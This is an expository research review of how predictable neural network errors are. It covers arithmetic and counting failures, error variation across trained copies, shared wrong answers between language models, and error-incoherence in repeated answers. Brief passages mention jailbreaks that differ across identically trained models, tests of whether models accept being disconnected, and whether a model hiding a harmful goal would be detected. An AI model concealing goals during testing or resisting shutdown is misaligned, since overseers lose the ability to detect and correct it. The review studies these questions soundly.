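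The proofs in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) match a long string with a shorter one that contains short patterns in nearly the same proportions, then bound how much a model's outputs on the two can differ. For the idealized models the paper covers, running the model on the shorter string would therefore quickly approximate its behavior on the longer one, including its errors. But the bound grows exponentially with the size of the attention weights, so it may be too loose to be useful for real networks.

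### Wrong answers in long arithmetic

Arithmetic is the clearest case where a model's wrong answers on longer inputs are predictable. *It Ain't That Bad* (2023) trained small transformers to add and multiply numbers of up to three digits, then tested them on four-digit numbers. Their answers generally matched the result of dropping the thousands digit from both numbers before calculating. Asked for 1,234 + 2,345, such a model would answer 579, the correct answer to 234 + 345.

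One line of code therefore predicts the network's wrong answer to a new problem without running the network. This description is short, quick to run and readable, so it is direct evidence against the hypothesis for this kind of failure. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) later scored models on longer additions against both this "modular truth" and the real answer.

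*Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension* (2022) reports an earlier experiment that found a partial pattern in a transformer's errors. The values 1000, 0 and −1000 made up nearly half of the most common errors, which suggests mistakes in carrying. The region of larger numbers on which the model succeeded changed with the random seed.

Models that generalize further can make errors that are less regular. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits, and the best setup worked on numbers of up to 100 digits. Generalization depended strongly on the training length. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not generalize to longer numbers, while those trained on up to 20 digits generalized to 25 and those trained on up to 30 generalized to 45.

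Excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had a single wrong digit. The wrong digits were spread roughly evenly over all positions, and the researchers found no systematic error. They suggest attention glitches as a possible cause.

Knowing that only one digit is wrong still makes a wrong answer much shorter to describe. It takes about 7 bits to specify which of 100 digits is wrong and about 3 more to specify its replacement, while an arbitrary 100-digit answer takes about 330. But those 10 bits per wrong answer, and the list of which sums go wrong, have no known shorter description. A person who knew this pattern could recognize a typical error but not predict the next one.

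### Where counting breaks down

*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) measured how far 126 language models and variants could count without tools. Each model was given a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were. A series of these tests determines the model's Stable Counting Capacity. The first test uses 16 random lengths within 20% of a central length of 32. A model passes if its average error is below 5% of the central length, and then moves on to longer rows. If it fails, the procedure searches between the longest length it has passed and the shortest it has failed.

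All the models broke down far below their advertised context limits, the most text they can take in. Their answers then jumped to numbers such as 500 (the most common), 1,000 and 2,000, rather than becoming gradually less accurate. Gemma 3 27B, a model with public weights, first failed at 27 items and then kept repeating answers such as 60 and, later, 100. About 5% of all replies contained no valid single number.

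Dai and Fan proposed that this happens because the model moves through a limited series of internal states as it reads the items, like someone counting on their fingers, and guesses when the states run out. In Gemma, one direction in the hidden state tracked the count closely until the model began to answer incorrectly. After that, the direction no longer changed with the count in an orderly way.

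The revised version of the study, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, covers 205 models and tests each length in turn. It defines capacity as the length up to which a model is exactly right more often than not. The median was 50 items and the maximum 627, and the median model stopped counting correctly after using 0.045% of its context window. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96. The catalogue goes up to the summer of 2026, so it doesn't show how far models released since then can count. Turning on reasoning left the median capacity unchanged, even though the models wrote about 224 times as many tokens. (A model that can run code can simply have a program count the items.)

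The revised version treats the finite resource as a hypothesis. One model counted 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs, so its limit is not a fixed number of states that it can use for any symbol. Giving models a second task also provided little support for the idea that tasks compete for a shared resource, because it clearly lowered the count for only one kind of task in each of the two models tested.

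Once someone has measured a model's capacity, the onset of failure is quite predictable. Accuracy usually fell from above 80% to below 20% as the input length increased by about a tenth of the capacity. Repeated measurements near the boundary in nine models had standard deviations of 0.7% to 6% of capacity. Scans that started from short lengths varied more. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) found a similar limit in pictures, where Gemini 3.7 Flash reliably counted up to about 150 dots but undercounted beyond that.

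The wrong answers themselves are also partly predictable. Many were round numbers, and others were off by a fixed amount, often close to 100 or 50. When Gemini 3.7 Flash went past its limit, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. The same error appeared in 31 of 62 cases when the model was asked to answer in words, and in 42 of 58 when it was asked to put spaces between the digits, so the error does not come from writing out the final number. For this model, the simple rule "subtract 100" predicts roughly half to three quarters of the errors, but not the rest. Other models had different offsets.

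Models can make regular mistakes even on short lists. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven older open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Qwen 2.5 32B often replaced an odd count with a nearby even one. On lists of common words, it counted 10 items correctly every time but 11 items only 5% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's errors were almost always undercounts, while OLMo 2 32B kept giving the same few medium-sized numbers. These lists are unlikely to be longer than those in the training data, so the results show only that counting errors can be regular and that a description of one model's errors may not fit another's.

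### Counts that a model stores but does not output

A network that gives the wrong count may still encode the right one. Researchers can check with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some quantity from the network's internal numbers. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) applied this method to models that had to count things mentioned in a short text. According to Garcia's summary of the same title, Qwen3-8B was right about 14% of the time, little better than guessing among nine digits, yet a probe could predict the correct count almost perfectly from the second layer onward.

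Garcia traces the failure to the last step, where the model compares its internal state with a stored list of numbers for each possible output token. The direction that encoded the count was almost unrelated to the directions for the digits. Retraining only the lists for the digits 1 to 9 raised accuracy to 61% when the model had to choose a digit. When it could write freely, it started to reason in words and its accuracy was zero. A broader adjustment to the attention weights raised accuracy on free answers to 83%.

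Ait Hou and colleagues found the same gap in their list task. When a model's answer was wrong, a probe still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases. Probes fitted to the model's actual answer matched it in only 40% to 76% of cases. In these networks, the correct count was easier to read from the internal state than the error was. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, although a more flexible probe might have predicted the wrong answers better.

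These results come from small counts, and they differ once the count exceeds a model's capacity. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* examined six open models and found that past this point, no probe could read the exact count, and in the last layer the probe's reading fell as the true count rose.

### Predictable onset and predictable content

The studies so far can be sorted by whether they give a way to predict where errors begin and what they will be.

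| Source | Onset | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, flip-flop | Errors appear on rare mixes of instructions, at rates that vary by seed | No known rule for which reads fail |
| *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* | Predicts which tasks fail | No prediction |
| *It Ain't That Bad* | Numbers with more than three digits | Predicted by one line of code |
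| *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* | Depends on training length | Usually one wrong digit, in no predictable place |
| *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* | Stable once measured | Partly predictable, from round numbers and fixed offsets |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | Depends on the model, and often on whether the count is odd | Partly predictable, with different patterns in different models |

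The two columns are largely independent. C-RASP predicts where errors begin for a wide range of tasks but doesn't describe the wrong answers, while the rule for four-digit sums gives the exact wrong answer but applies to only one narrow task. An error record can therefore be long even when it is well understood where the errors begin.

### Prompts that break a training rule

An input can also be unfamiliar because it breaks a rule that every training example followed. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on strings that obeyed two rules. In one language, every string had equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's came first. The researchers then gave the networks prompts such as bbaab, which breaks the order rule, but a network can still make the numbers equal by adding one more a. Since the researchers choose where the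 unfamiliar inputs begin, they only need to find out what the network does with them.

The transformers made the numbers of a's and b's equal in 66% of their completions, compared with 38% for LSTMs and 15% for random output. They also followed the order rule within the part they added, never putting an a after a b. These two short statements describe much of their behavior on prompts unlike anything in training. With nested brackets of two kinds, transformers followed the rule that the prompt had not broken 98% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because Mészáros and colleagues reported the best accuracy during training and counted only completions that the network had properly ended.

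The transformers did much worse when the unbroken rule required an even number of a's (a parity task). In one such language, they followed the rule 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points across five training runs. They did no better on ordinary prompts, so breaking the other rule did not cause the poor results.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that a network learns simpler rules first and falls back on them when a prompt breaks the others. In the a's-and-b's language, a transformer learned the order rule before it learned to match the numbers. This could explain why the order rule held in every completion, but not which third of the completions had unequal numbers. The share with unequal numbers also varied by about 16 percentage points across five transformers trained on the same language.

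## Comparing errors across many trained copies

Copies of a network trained on the same data, like Mészáros and colleagues' transformers, can differ because of the random seed, a number that sets such things as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Researchers can measure the effect of the seed by training many copies of a network with different seeds and giving them all the same test inputs. Errors that every copy makes come from the task, the data or the architecture, so one description covers all the copies. Errors that depend on the seed need a separate description for each copy. (A language model can also vary between repeated answers to the same question, which is a different matter.)

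### Counting the bits for each copy

Suppose a fraction p_i of all copies get input i wrong, and errors on different inputs are independent. Someone who already knows these fractions can then record where one particular copy goes wrong in about Σ H(p_i) bits, where:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

H(p) is 0 when all copies get the input right or all get it wrong, because there is nothing left to record. H(p) is highest, at 1 bit, when half get it wrong.

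For example, suppose that of 1,000 inputs, 900 never cause an error, 40 always do, and 60 do in half of all copies. Specifying which inputs belong to which group takes about 558 bits. Recording each copy's errors then takes 60 bits, one for each uncertain input. A typical copy makes 70 errors, and a plain list of them would take about 362 bits. The plain list is therefore shorter for a single copy (362 bits against 618), but using the groups is shorter for two copies (678 bits against 723) and much shorter for 100 (about 6,600 against 36,000).

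The 558 bits might also shrink. If the 40 inputs that always cause errors are the 40 longest, a few words can describe them. If they have nothing in common, the list stays long, but it only has to be written once.

The sum Σ H(p_i) is an upper limit on the average number of bits needed per copy, and related errors can reduce the number needed. If each copy gets either all of the 60 uncertain inputs right or all of them wrong, one bit is enough instead of 60. Checking inputs two at a time can miss relationships among errors. For example, suppose six fair coins are tossed for each copy. The six tosses can be grouped into 63 different non-empty sets, so each of the 60 inputs can be assigned its own set. If a copy gets an input wrong whenever that input's set contains an odd number of heads, the errors on any two inputs look unrelated, yet six bits determine which of the 60 answers are wrong.

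### Image classifiers with nearly independent errors

The largest experiment of this kind is in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023; first posted as *Calibrated Chaos*). Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested every copy on the same 10,000 images. The copies averaged 94.42% accuracy, but the best and worst differed by 1.4 percentage points.

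The differences in test performance between copies were almost entirely luck. Jordan split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of copies that did best on one half. On the other half, those copies were only 0.02 points better than average.

Errors on individual images were also close to independent. For instance, 36.2% of copies correctly labeled one image and 60.7% correctly labeled another. If the two were independent, 21.97% of copies would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among all of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the rate expected under independence by more than two percentage points. If errors were independent, the standard deviation of accuracy between copies would be 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.149.

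This was true only of fully trained networks. After 4 passes through the training data instead of 64, the measured standard deviation was 0.56 points, compared with 0.22 expected under independence, so some of the briefly trained copies really were better than others.

Jordan's standard deviation of 0.145 points on 10,000 images means that Σ p_i(1 − p_i) is about 210, where p_i is the share of copies that get image i wrong. That puts the total entropy, Σ H(p_i), between about 840 and 1,700 bits. Listing one copy's 558 or so errors takes about 3,100 bits, so knowing how often other copies get each image wrong removes roughly half to three quarters of that length. The remainder depends on the seed, and checking pairs of images reveals almost no pattern in it. This supports the hypothesis as a claim about description length, but the images were in-distribution, and near-independence between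 pairs doesn't rule out a pattern that involves many images at once.

Jordan links this variation to a property called calibration. If 30% to 40% of the copies label each image in some group "cat", then about 30% to 40% of those images are cats. So when all the copies agree on a label, it is almost always right, and few images get the same wrong label from every copy. For yes/no tasks, perfect calibration makes Σ p_i(1 − p_i) equal to half the average number of errors. Since H(p) is never less than 4p(1 − p), Σ H(p_i) is at least two bits per error. Jordan used the same relationship to predict, very accurately, the variation in accuracy for 511 yes/no tasks made from the CIFAR-10 classes.

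The seed itself has no special role. When Jordan multiplied one initial weight by 1.001 and changed nothing else, the new network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Ly and Gong measured the same sensitivity to starting weights.

### Image classifiers on unfamiliar pictures

Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, to see what happens out of distribution. For each test set, Jordan measured the variation in accuracy and subtracted the part that independent errors would produce. The remainder is an estimate of how much the copies truly differ in quality on that kind of image.

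| Test images | Estimated true standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, meant to match the original | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet, a shifted set | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, a shifted set | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, a shifted set | 0.257 points |

On the shifted sets, errors tended to rise and fall together, so they were no longer independent. Copies that did well on ImageNet-Sketch also tended to do well on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like images, but performance on one explained only 14% of the variation in performance on the other. Performance on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet was essentially unrelated. Jordan does not know why errors stop being independent on shifted images.

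Errors on different OOD images tend slightly to occur in the same trained copies, which one would not expect if OOD errors were just more random than in-distribution errors. A standard deviation of 0.257 points corresponds to an average covariance of about 0.000007 between the errors on two images. Unless the relationship is concentrated in particular groups of images, knowing about it would barely shorten the record of which images a copy gets wrong.

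### One hundred copies of BERT

An earlier experiment found much larger differences out of distribution. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top.

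On 9,815 in-distribution examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 examples and wrong on 526, and they differed on the other 2,763. On average, two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time. That limits Σ H(p_i) to about 1,700 bits, while a plain list of one copy's errors takes about 6,200. Most of the record is therefore common to all the copies.

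Some of the 526 shared errors have simple explanations. In several cases the dataset's label seems to be wrong, and others require counting or knowledge of the world, such as how long a forearm is. But McCoy and colleagues could not explain why every copy failed on "Clearly, yes" followed by "Obviously, the answer is yes."

The out-of-distribution test, HANS, used sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is assuming that a sentence follows from another whenever all its words appear there. By that rule, "The doctor visited the lawyer" would wrongly imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the 100 copies.

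The copies' scores did not vary as widely on other parts of the test. Nearly every copy wrongly concluded from "The senators were helped by the managers" that the senators helped the managers, and none scored above 4% on sentences of this type. The word-overlap rule describes almost all of those answers for all 100 copies. It describes the lowest-scoring copies' answers on the swapped sentences equally well, but it does not explain many of the other copies' answers.

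*The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) split the variation between seeds into a part from individual examples and a part from examples whose errors are correlated. The individual part was about the same size on standard tests and on tests like HANS, but the correlated part was much larger on tests like HANS and accounted for most of their instability. Because of this correlation, Σ H(p_i) overstates how many bits are needed to record each copy's errors on those tests.

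*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that such copies form two clusters when their weights are compared, and that knowing a copy's cluster helps predict its out-of-distribution accuracy. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains that copies that use sentence structure and copies that rely on word overlap lie in separate basins, or low regions of the training loss. The two groups differ mainly in their later layers. One bit specifying the cluster can therefore replace part of each copy's record, but not all of it, because copies near the border of the better cluster behave a little more like the word-overlap copies.

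Copies of BERT can differ even on familiar kinds of input. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of each of two sizes of BERT to recognize paraphrases. The smaller model's errors were close to independent on in-distribution examples, but the larger model's training was unstable, and its copies truly differed in quality by about two percentage points.

### Repeating the pretraining

McCoy and colleagues suspected that copies would differ even more if pretraining were repeated too. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) repeated pretraining with different seeds and measured a form of gender bias in the resulting models. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.11 across pretraining seeds, about twice the 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference.

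*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small language models with the same kind of safety training. The study found that which jailbreak prompts worked on a model depended much more on its particular pretraining run than on its training data, though the data strongly affected how often the model failed.

Copies of larger models may differ less from one another. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities assigned by copies of a model. During training, the copies first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Copies also agreed more on common words than on rare ones. The study measured predictions rather than errors,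 but copies that assign the same probabilities will also tend to make the same mistakes.

### Three rules in 270 bracket classifiers

Li and colleagues provide the clearest case of networks that agree on familiar inputs but follow different rules on others. Machine learning researchers call a task underspecified when its data allow this, a term that Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) define in *Predicting is not Understanding*. Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers. They trained 15 copies for each combination of settings, using five sets of initial weights and three orderings of the data.

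On the 1,000 out-of-distribution strings, which have equal numbers of each bracket but improper nesting, the networks' outputs formed three clusters. Two matched rules that both fit the training data, one requiring equal numbers of each bracket and the other requiring proper nesting. Networks in the third cluster unexpectedly accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest.

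| Rule | Answer on the OOD strings | Score by the nesting rule | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | Always accept | 0% | 66 followed it exactly |
| Proper nesting | Always reject | 100% | 3 followed it exactly, and 25 more scored at least 90% |
| First symbol | Accept if the first bracket is an opening one | About 55% | 12 gave nearly identical answers |

The first-symbol networks can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it would have wrongly accepted about half of the unbalanced ones. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early in training. Many one-layer networks seemed to go through a stage when they answered out-of-distribution strings this way. The rule lasted only in networks trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights.

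The settings influenced which rule a network learned. One-layer networks never learned nesting, most two-layer networks came close to learning it, and three-layer networks varied the most. Changing only the random initial weights, or only the random order of the data, could also change a network's out-of-distribution score by more than 90 percentage points.

For the 78 networks in the table that followed the equal-numbers or first-symbol rule, one line of code predicts all or nearly all of the answers to 1,000 unfamiliar strings. The code is fast and readable, and specifying which of the three rules applies takes less than two bits. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis at the level of rules.

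The evidence is weaker for the other networks. A network that follows the nesting rule on 90% of the strings has 100 exceptions, and listing them takes up to 464 bits if they have no pattern. Only 53% of the networks reached a score below 20% or above 80% and stayed in that range for the rest of training. Apart from the first-symbol group, the remainder had scores in between or reached their final range very late, and none of the three rules is known to describe them well.

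The test also favors simple descriptions. Li and colleagues built the OOD set to separate two named rules, so every string in it satisfies one and breaks the other. A network that follows the equal-numbers rule accepts every string, but so would a network that simply accepted anything unfamiliar. None of the strings was longer than 40 brackets, the maximum in training. The same networks might make much less regular errors on longer strings, where they would have to count higher than they did in training.

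### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues also tried to predict which rule a network would follow without testing it on any out-of-distribution strings. For each attention head, a unit that computes its own set of attention weights, they recorded the weight on every bracket when the network reached the end of the string.

A bracket's depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In a properly nested string, the depth never falls below zero. Some heads gave every bracket with negative depth more weight than any other bracket, or gave every one of them less. The researchers classed a head as depth-tracking if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both negative and non-negative depths.

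Networks with an attention head that tracked depth on in-distribution strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on OOD strings. Networks with such a head still tended to score higher than others with the same number of layers and weight decay, wherever the scores varied enough to tell, so those settings don't fully explain the link. A network's attention on familiar strings can therefore help predict its OOD behavior, but Li and colleagues needed a large population of networks and their OOD results to learn this.

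One might assume that these heads carry out the nesting rule. To test this, the researchers replaced all the attention weights in each network with equal ones, which removes any depth tracking. In networks whose heads singled out negative depths on OOD strings, OOD accuracy fell, as expected. But in networks with another type of depth-tracking head, called sign-matching, it rose. Those heads were just as good a sign that a network would follow the nesting rule, yet they were interfering with it. (Equalizing one head at a time gave weaker effects in the same directions.)

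Sign-matching heads favor brackets with negative depth if the string's final depth is negative, and brackets with non-negative depth otherwise. The OOD strings all end at depth zero, so these heads should favor brackets with non-negative depth, but a quarter of them did the opposite. Of the heads that tracked depth on familiar strings, 23% did not meet the 80% standard on OOD strings.

This partly supports the hypothesis at the level of mechanisms. An engineer who described every depth-tracking head from its behavior on familiar strings would be wrong about nearly a quarter of them on unfamiliar ones, even if the engineer had predicted the whole network's rule correctly. A correct description would have to cover both kinds of string, so it would be longer, though perhaps not by much, because the sign-matching heads that changed still followed a simple pattern. A head can also change its behavior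 without causing any errors.

Removing attention by equalizing its weights lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.5% on average but often changed out-of-distribution accuracy substantially, and the two effects were only weakly correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

### Wrong answers shared by different language models

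Copies of one network have the same architecture and usually the same data. Models from different companies differ in both, but they still make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

When two models on a leaderboard called HELM both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. This average covers 71 models. Each question had three wrong options, so picking among them at random would produce a match 33% of the time. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong options, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models matched more often if they came from the same company, were similar in size or had the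 same base architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even after adjusting for those factors. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although there is no publicly stated connection between them.

Knowing another model's wrong answers, when they match 60% of the time, shortens the record of a model's errors by only about 13.5%. Recording which of three equally likely wrong options a model chose takes log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. With a 60% match rate, and the other two options equally likely, it takes about 1.37 bits. A second language model is also neither a short nor a fast description of the first, since it may be just as large. Its answers shorten the record only for someone who already has them.

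Shared errors are stronger evidence against the hypothesis if their cause can be identified. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and better models may tend to choose those. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, as they did for BERT.

On some questions, nearly every model makes the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models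 had the correct answer.

Choosing models from different families reduces the overlap only slightly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they do so at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept it is:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they would both accept 4% of those claims. Gorbett and colleagues used linear probes to read judgments from models' internal states and found an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. With 20% error rates, those correlations would raise the rate of shared errors to 9.8% and 8.2%. The measured rates were 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With another kind of probe, models from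 different families shared slightly more errors than models from the same family, because shared errors also depend on each model's own error rate.

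## Comparing errors across repeated answers from one model

A single language model can give different answers to the same question, even though its weights stay fixed. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Asking the same question many times shows which errors repeat and which appear only in some answers.

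### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Statisticians divide a predictor's error into two parts. Bias is the error of its average prediction, and variance is the spread of individual predictions around that average. Traditionally, the average is over retrained copies. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead keep one model fixed and average over its repeated answers. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions:

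error-incoherence = (sum of variances) / (sum of bias² + variance)

The Brier score is one way to measure error on multiple-choice questions. For a question with four options, each answer becomes a list of four numbers, containing 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. Its error is the sum of squared differences from the correct answer's list, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

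Suppose A is correct, and a model picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Its average list is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and the correct list is (1, 0, 0, 0), so bias² is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The squared distance from the average is 0.32 when the model answers A and 0.72 when it answers B, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48. Error-incoherence is 0.48 / (0.32 + 0.48) = 0.6.

| Behavior on a four-option question | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
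|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, otherwise picks one particular wrong option | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly among all four options | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Guesses evenly among the three wrong options | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Right 95% of the time, otherwise picks one particular wrong option | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.95 |

The model that guesses evenly scores lower than the 60/40 model, even though its answers are as random as possible. Its variance is higher, but its bias is higher by an even larger amount because its average prediction is much further from the correct answer.

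In general, if p is the chance of a right answer and s is the chance that two wrong answers to the question match, the Brier version for one question is (1 + p − (1 − p)s) / 2. A model that is never right on a question can't score above 0.5, however scattered its answers are. A score near 1 means the model usually gets the question right and is occasionally wrong.

The calculation is simpler when each attempt either passes or fails, as with a software test. Error-incoherence is then the chance that the model would succeed if it retried a task after a randomly chosen failure.

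### Less consistent errors after longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. They gave the models two multiple-choice tests (GPQA, on graduate-level science, and MMLU, on general knowledge), 500 software repairs from a benchmark called SWE-bench, and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected.

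Each question was asked at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, each question was asked three times with each of ten different sets of example questions before it, so part of the variation comes from the prompt. The Claude and OpenAI models could express doubt by giving a probability for each option. The main results use a version of the calculation based on these probabilities, but the Brier version gave similar results.

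When the researchers grouped questions by average reasoning length, error-incoherence rose with length across the models and tasks. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions a model took. Bias has no clear meaning for open-ended safety questions, so for those they measured only how much the answers varied. The answers generally varied more after longer reasoning.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this trend. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at that question's median reasoning length. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two halves had similar average accuracy. Splitting SWE-bench runs by their number of actions gave the same result.

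Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so length alone is unlikely to increase it. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model has run into trouble.

Averaging several answers, called ensembling, also made errors more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and compared averages of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. In the 60/40 example, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.27. Ensembling is practical for exam questions but often not for an agent whose actions can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

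### The mixed effect of model size

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU. On easy questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest ones, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Error-incoherence on these questions also rose with size for Gemma 3 models, but not for Llama 3 models.

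In another experiment, the researchers trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models finished closer to that point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so error-incoherence rose.

However, this experiment doesn't seem to measure variation between repeated answers. The models always chose the most likely token, so the same starting point should always lead to the same path. The variance apparently comes from comparing the endpoints of 4,096 paths with different starting points, so it measures how errors differ across inputs.

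The study also includes an earlier survey of 15 people. Some ranked AI models, animals, people and organizations by intelligence, and others ranked the same list by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second.

### Objections and replies

Critics objected that the measure is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". A model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent by this measure. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias² of 0.000001 is almost never wrong, yet 99.9% of its error counts as incoherent. A game player who randomizes for good strategic reasons could also get a high incoherence score.

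The authors agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used it for the quantity that the revised paper calls "error-incoherence". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, accepted the example of the broken model but argued that the nearly perfect model's high score would still be reassuring, because if such a model pursued a goal that its training had not given it, the goal would probably change from one run to the next.

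Some critics worried about a model that hides a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would consistently produce an unwanted outcome, which the measure counts as bias. That follows from the definition of bias, but a test can detect the bias only if the model acts on its goal during the test.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) examines coherence in a sense closer to the ordinary one, namely whether a model's preferences change in a consistent direction as researchers vary one feature of a choice. Turning on reasoning raised this consistency by 17 to 33 percentage points in three sizes of GPT-5.4, while model size had no steady effect. More reasoning can therefore accompany greater coherence in this sense and less in another.

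A second objection was that the original abstract overstated the effect of size, because larger models were equally or more coherent in most comparisons. Sohl-Dickstein answered that incoherence clearly rose with size in two of the three settings, the survey and the imitation optimizer, and that the study concluded only that scale does not consistently make errors more coherent. That weaker conclusion is sound, but only the language-model comparison uses repeated answers, and its results are mixed. The survey records people's opinions, and the optimizer experiment compares different inputs.

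The third objection concerns the median split. For many questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two options, while longer arguments exist for several. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. Sohl-Dickstein replied to critics in general that the link with length is extremely robust, but this critic accepted the link and disputed only its cause, which the paper says it did not investigate. Nobody has tested this explanation, for example by checking how many options can be defended at each length.

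*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that one score mixes several causes. An agent may lose track of information from early in a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the relevant information and still choose badly. The essay proposes repeating the key information just before the agent's decision and checking whether the failure disappears. If this fixed most failures, "it loses track of early instructions" would describe them readably, even if the resulting behavior differed on every run. The essay predicts that repeating the information would fix most failures, but it reports no results.

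### Repeated failures in newer models

No direct replication on newer models seems to exist, but several studies have measured how often failures repeat. The most recent, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. Each model answered every question six times.

The study reports how often one attempt fails and how often four attempts at the same question all fail. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that, after one failure, three more attempts would also fail.

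| Model | Attempts that failed | Chance that three more attempts also fail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | about 95% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.4% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 52% |

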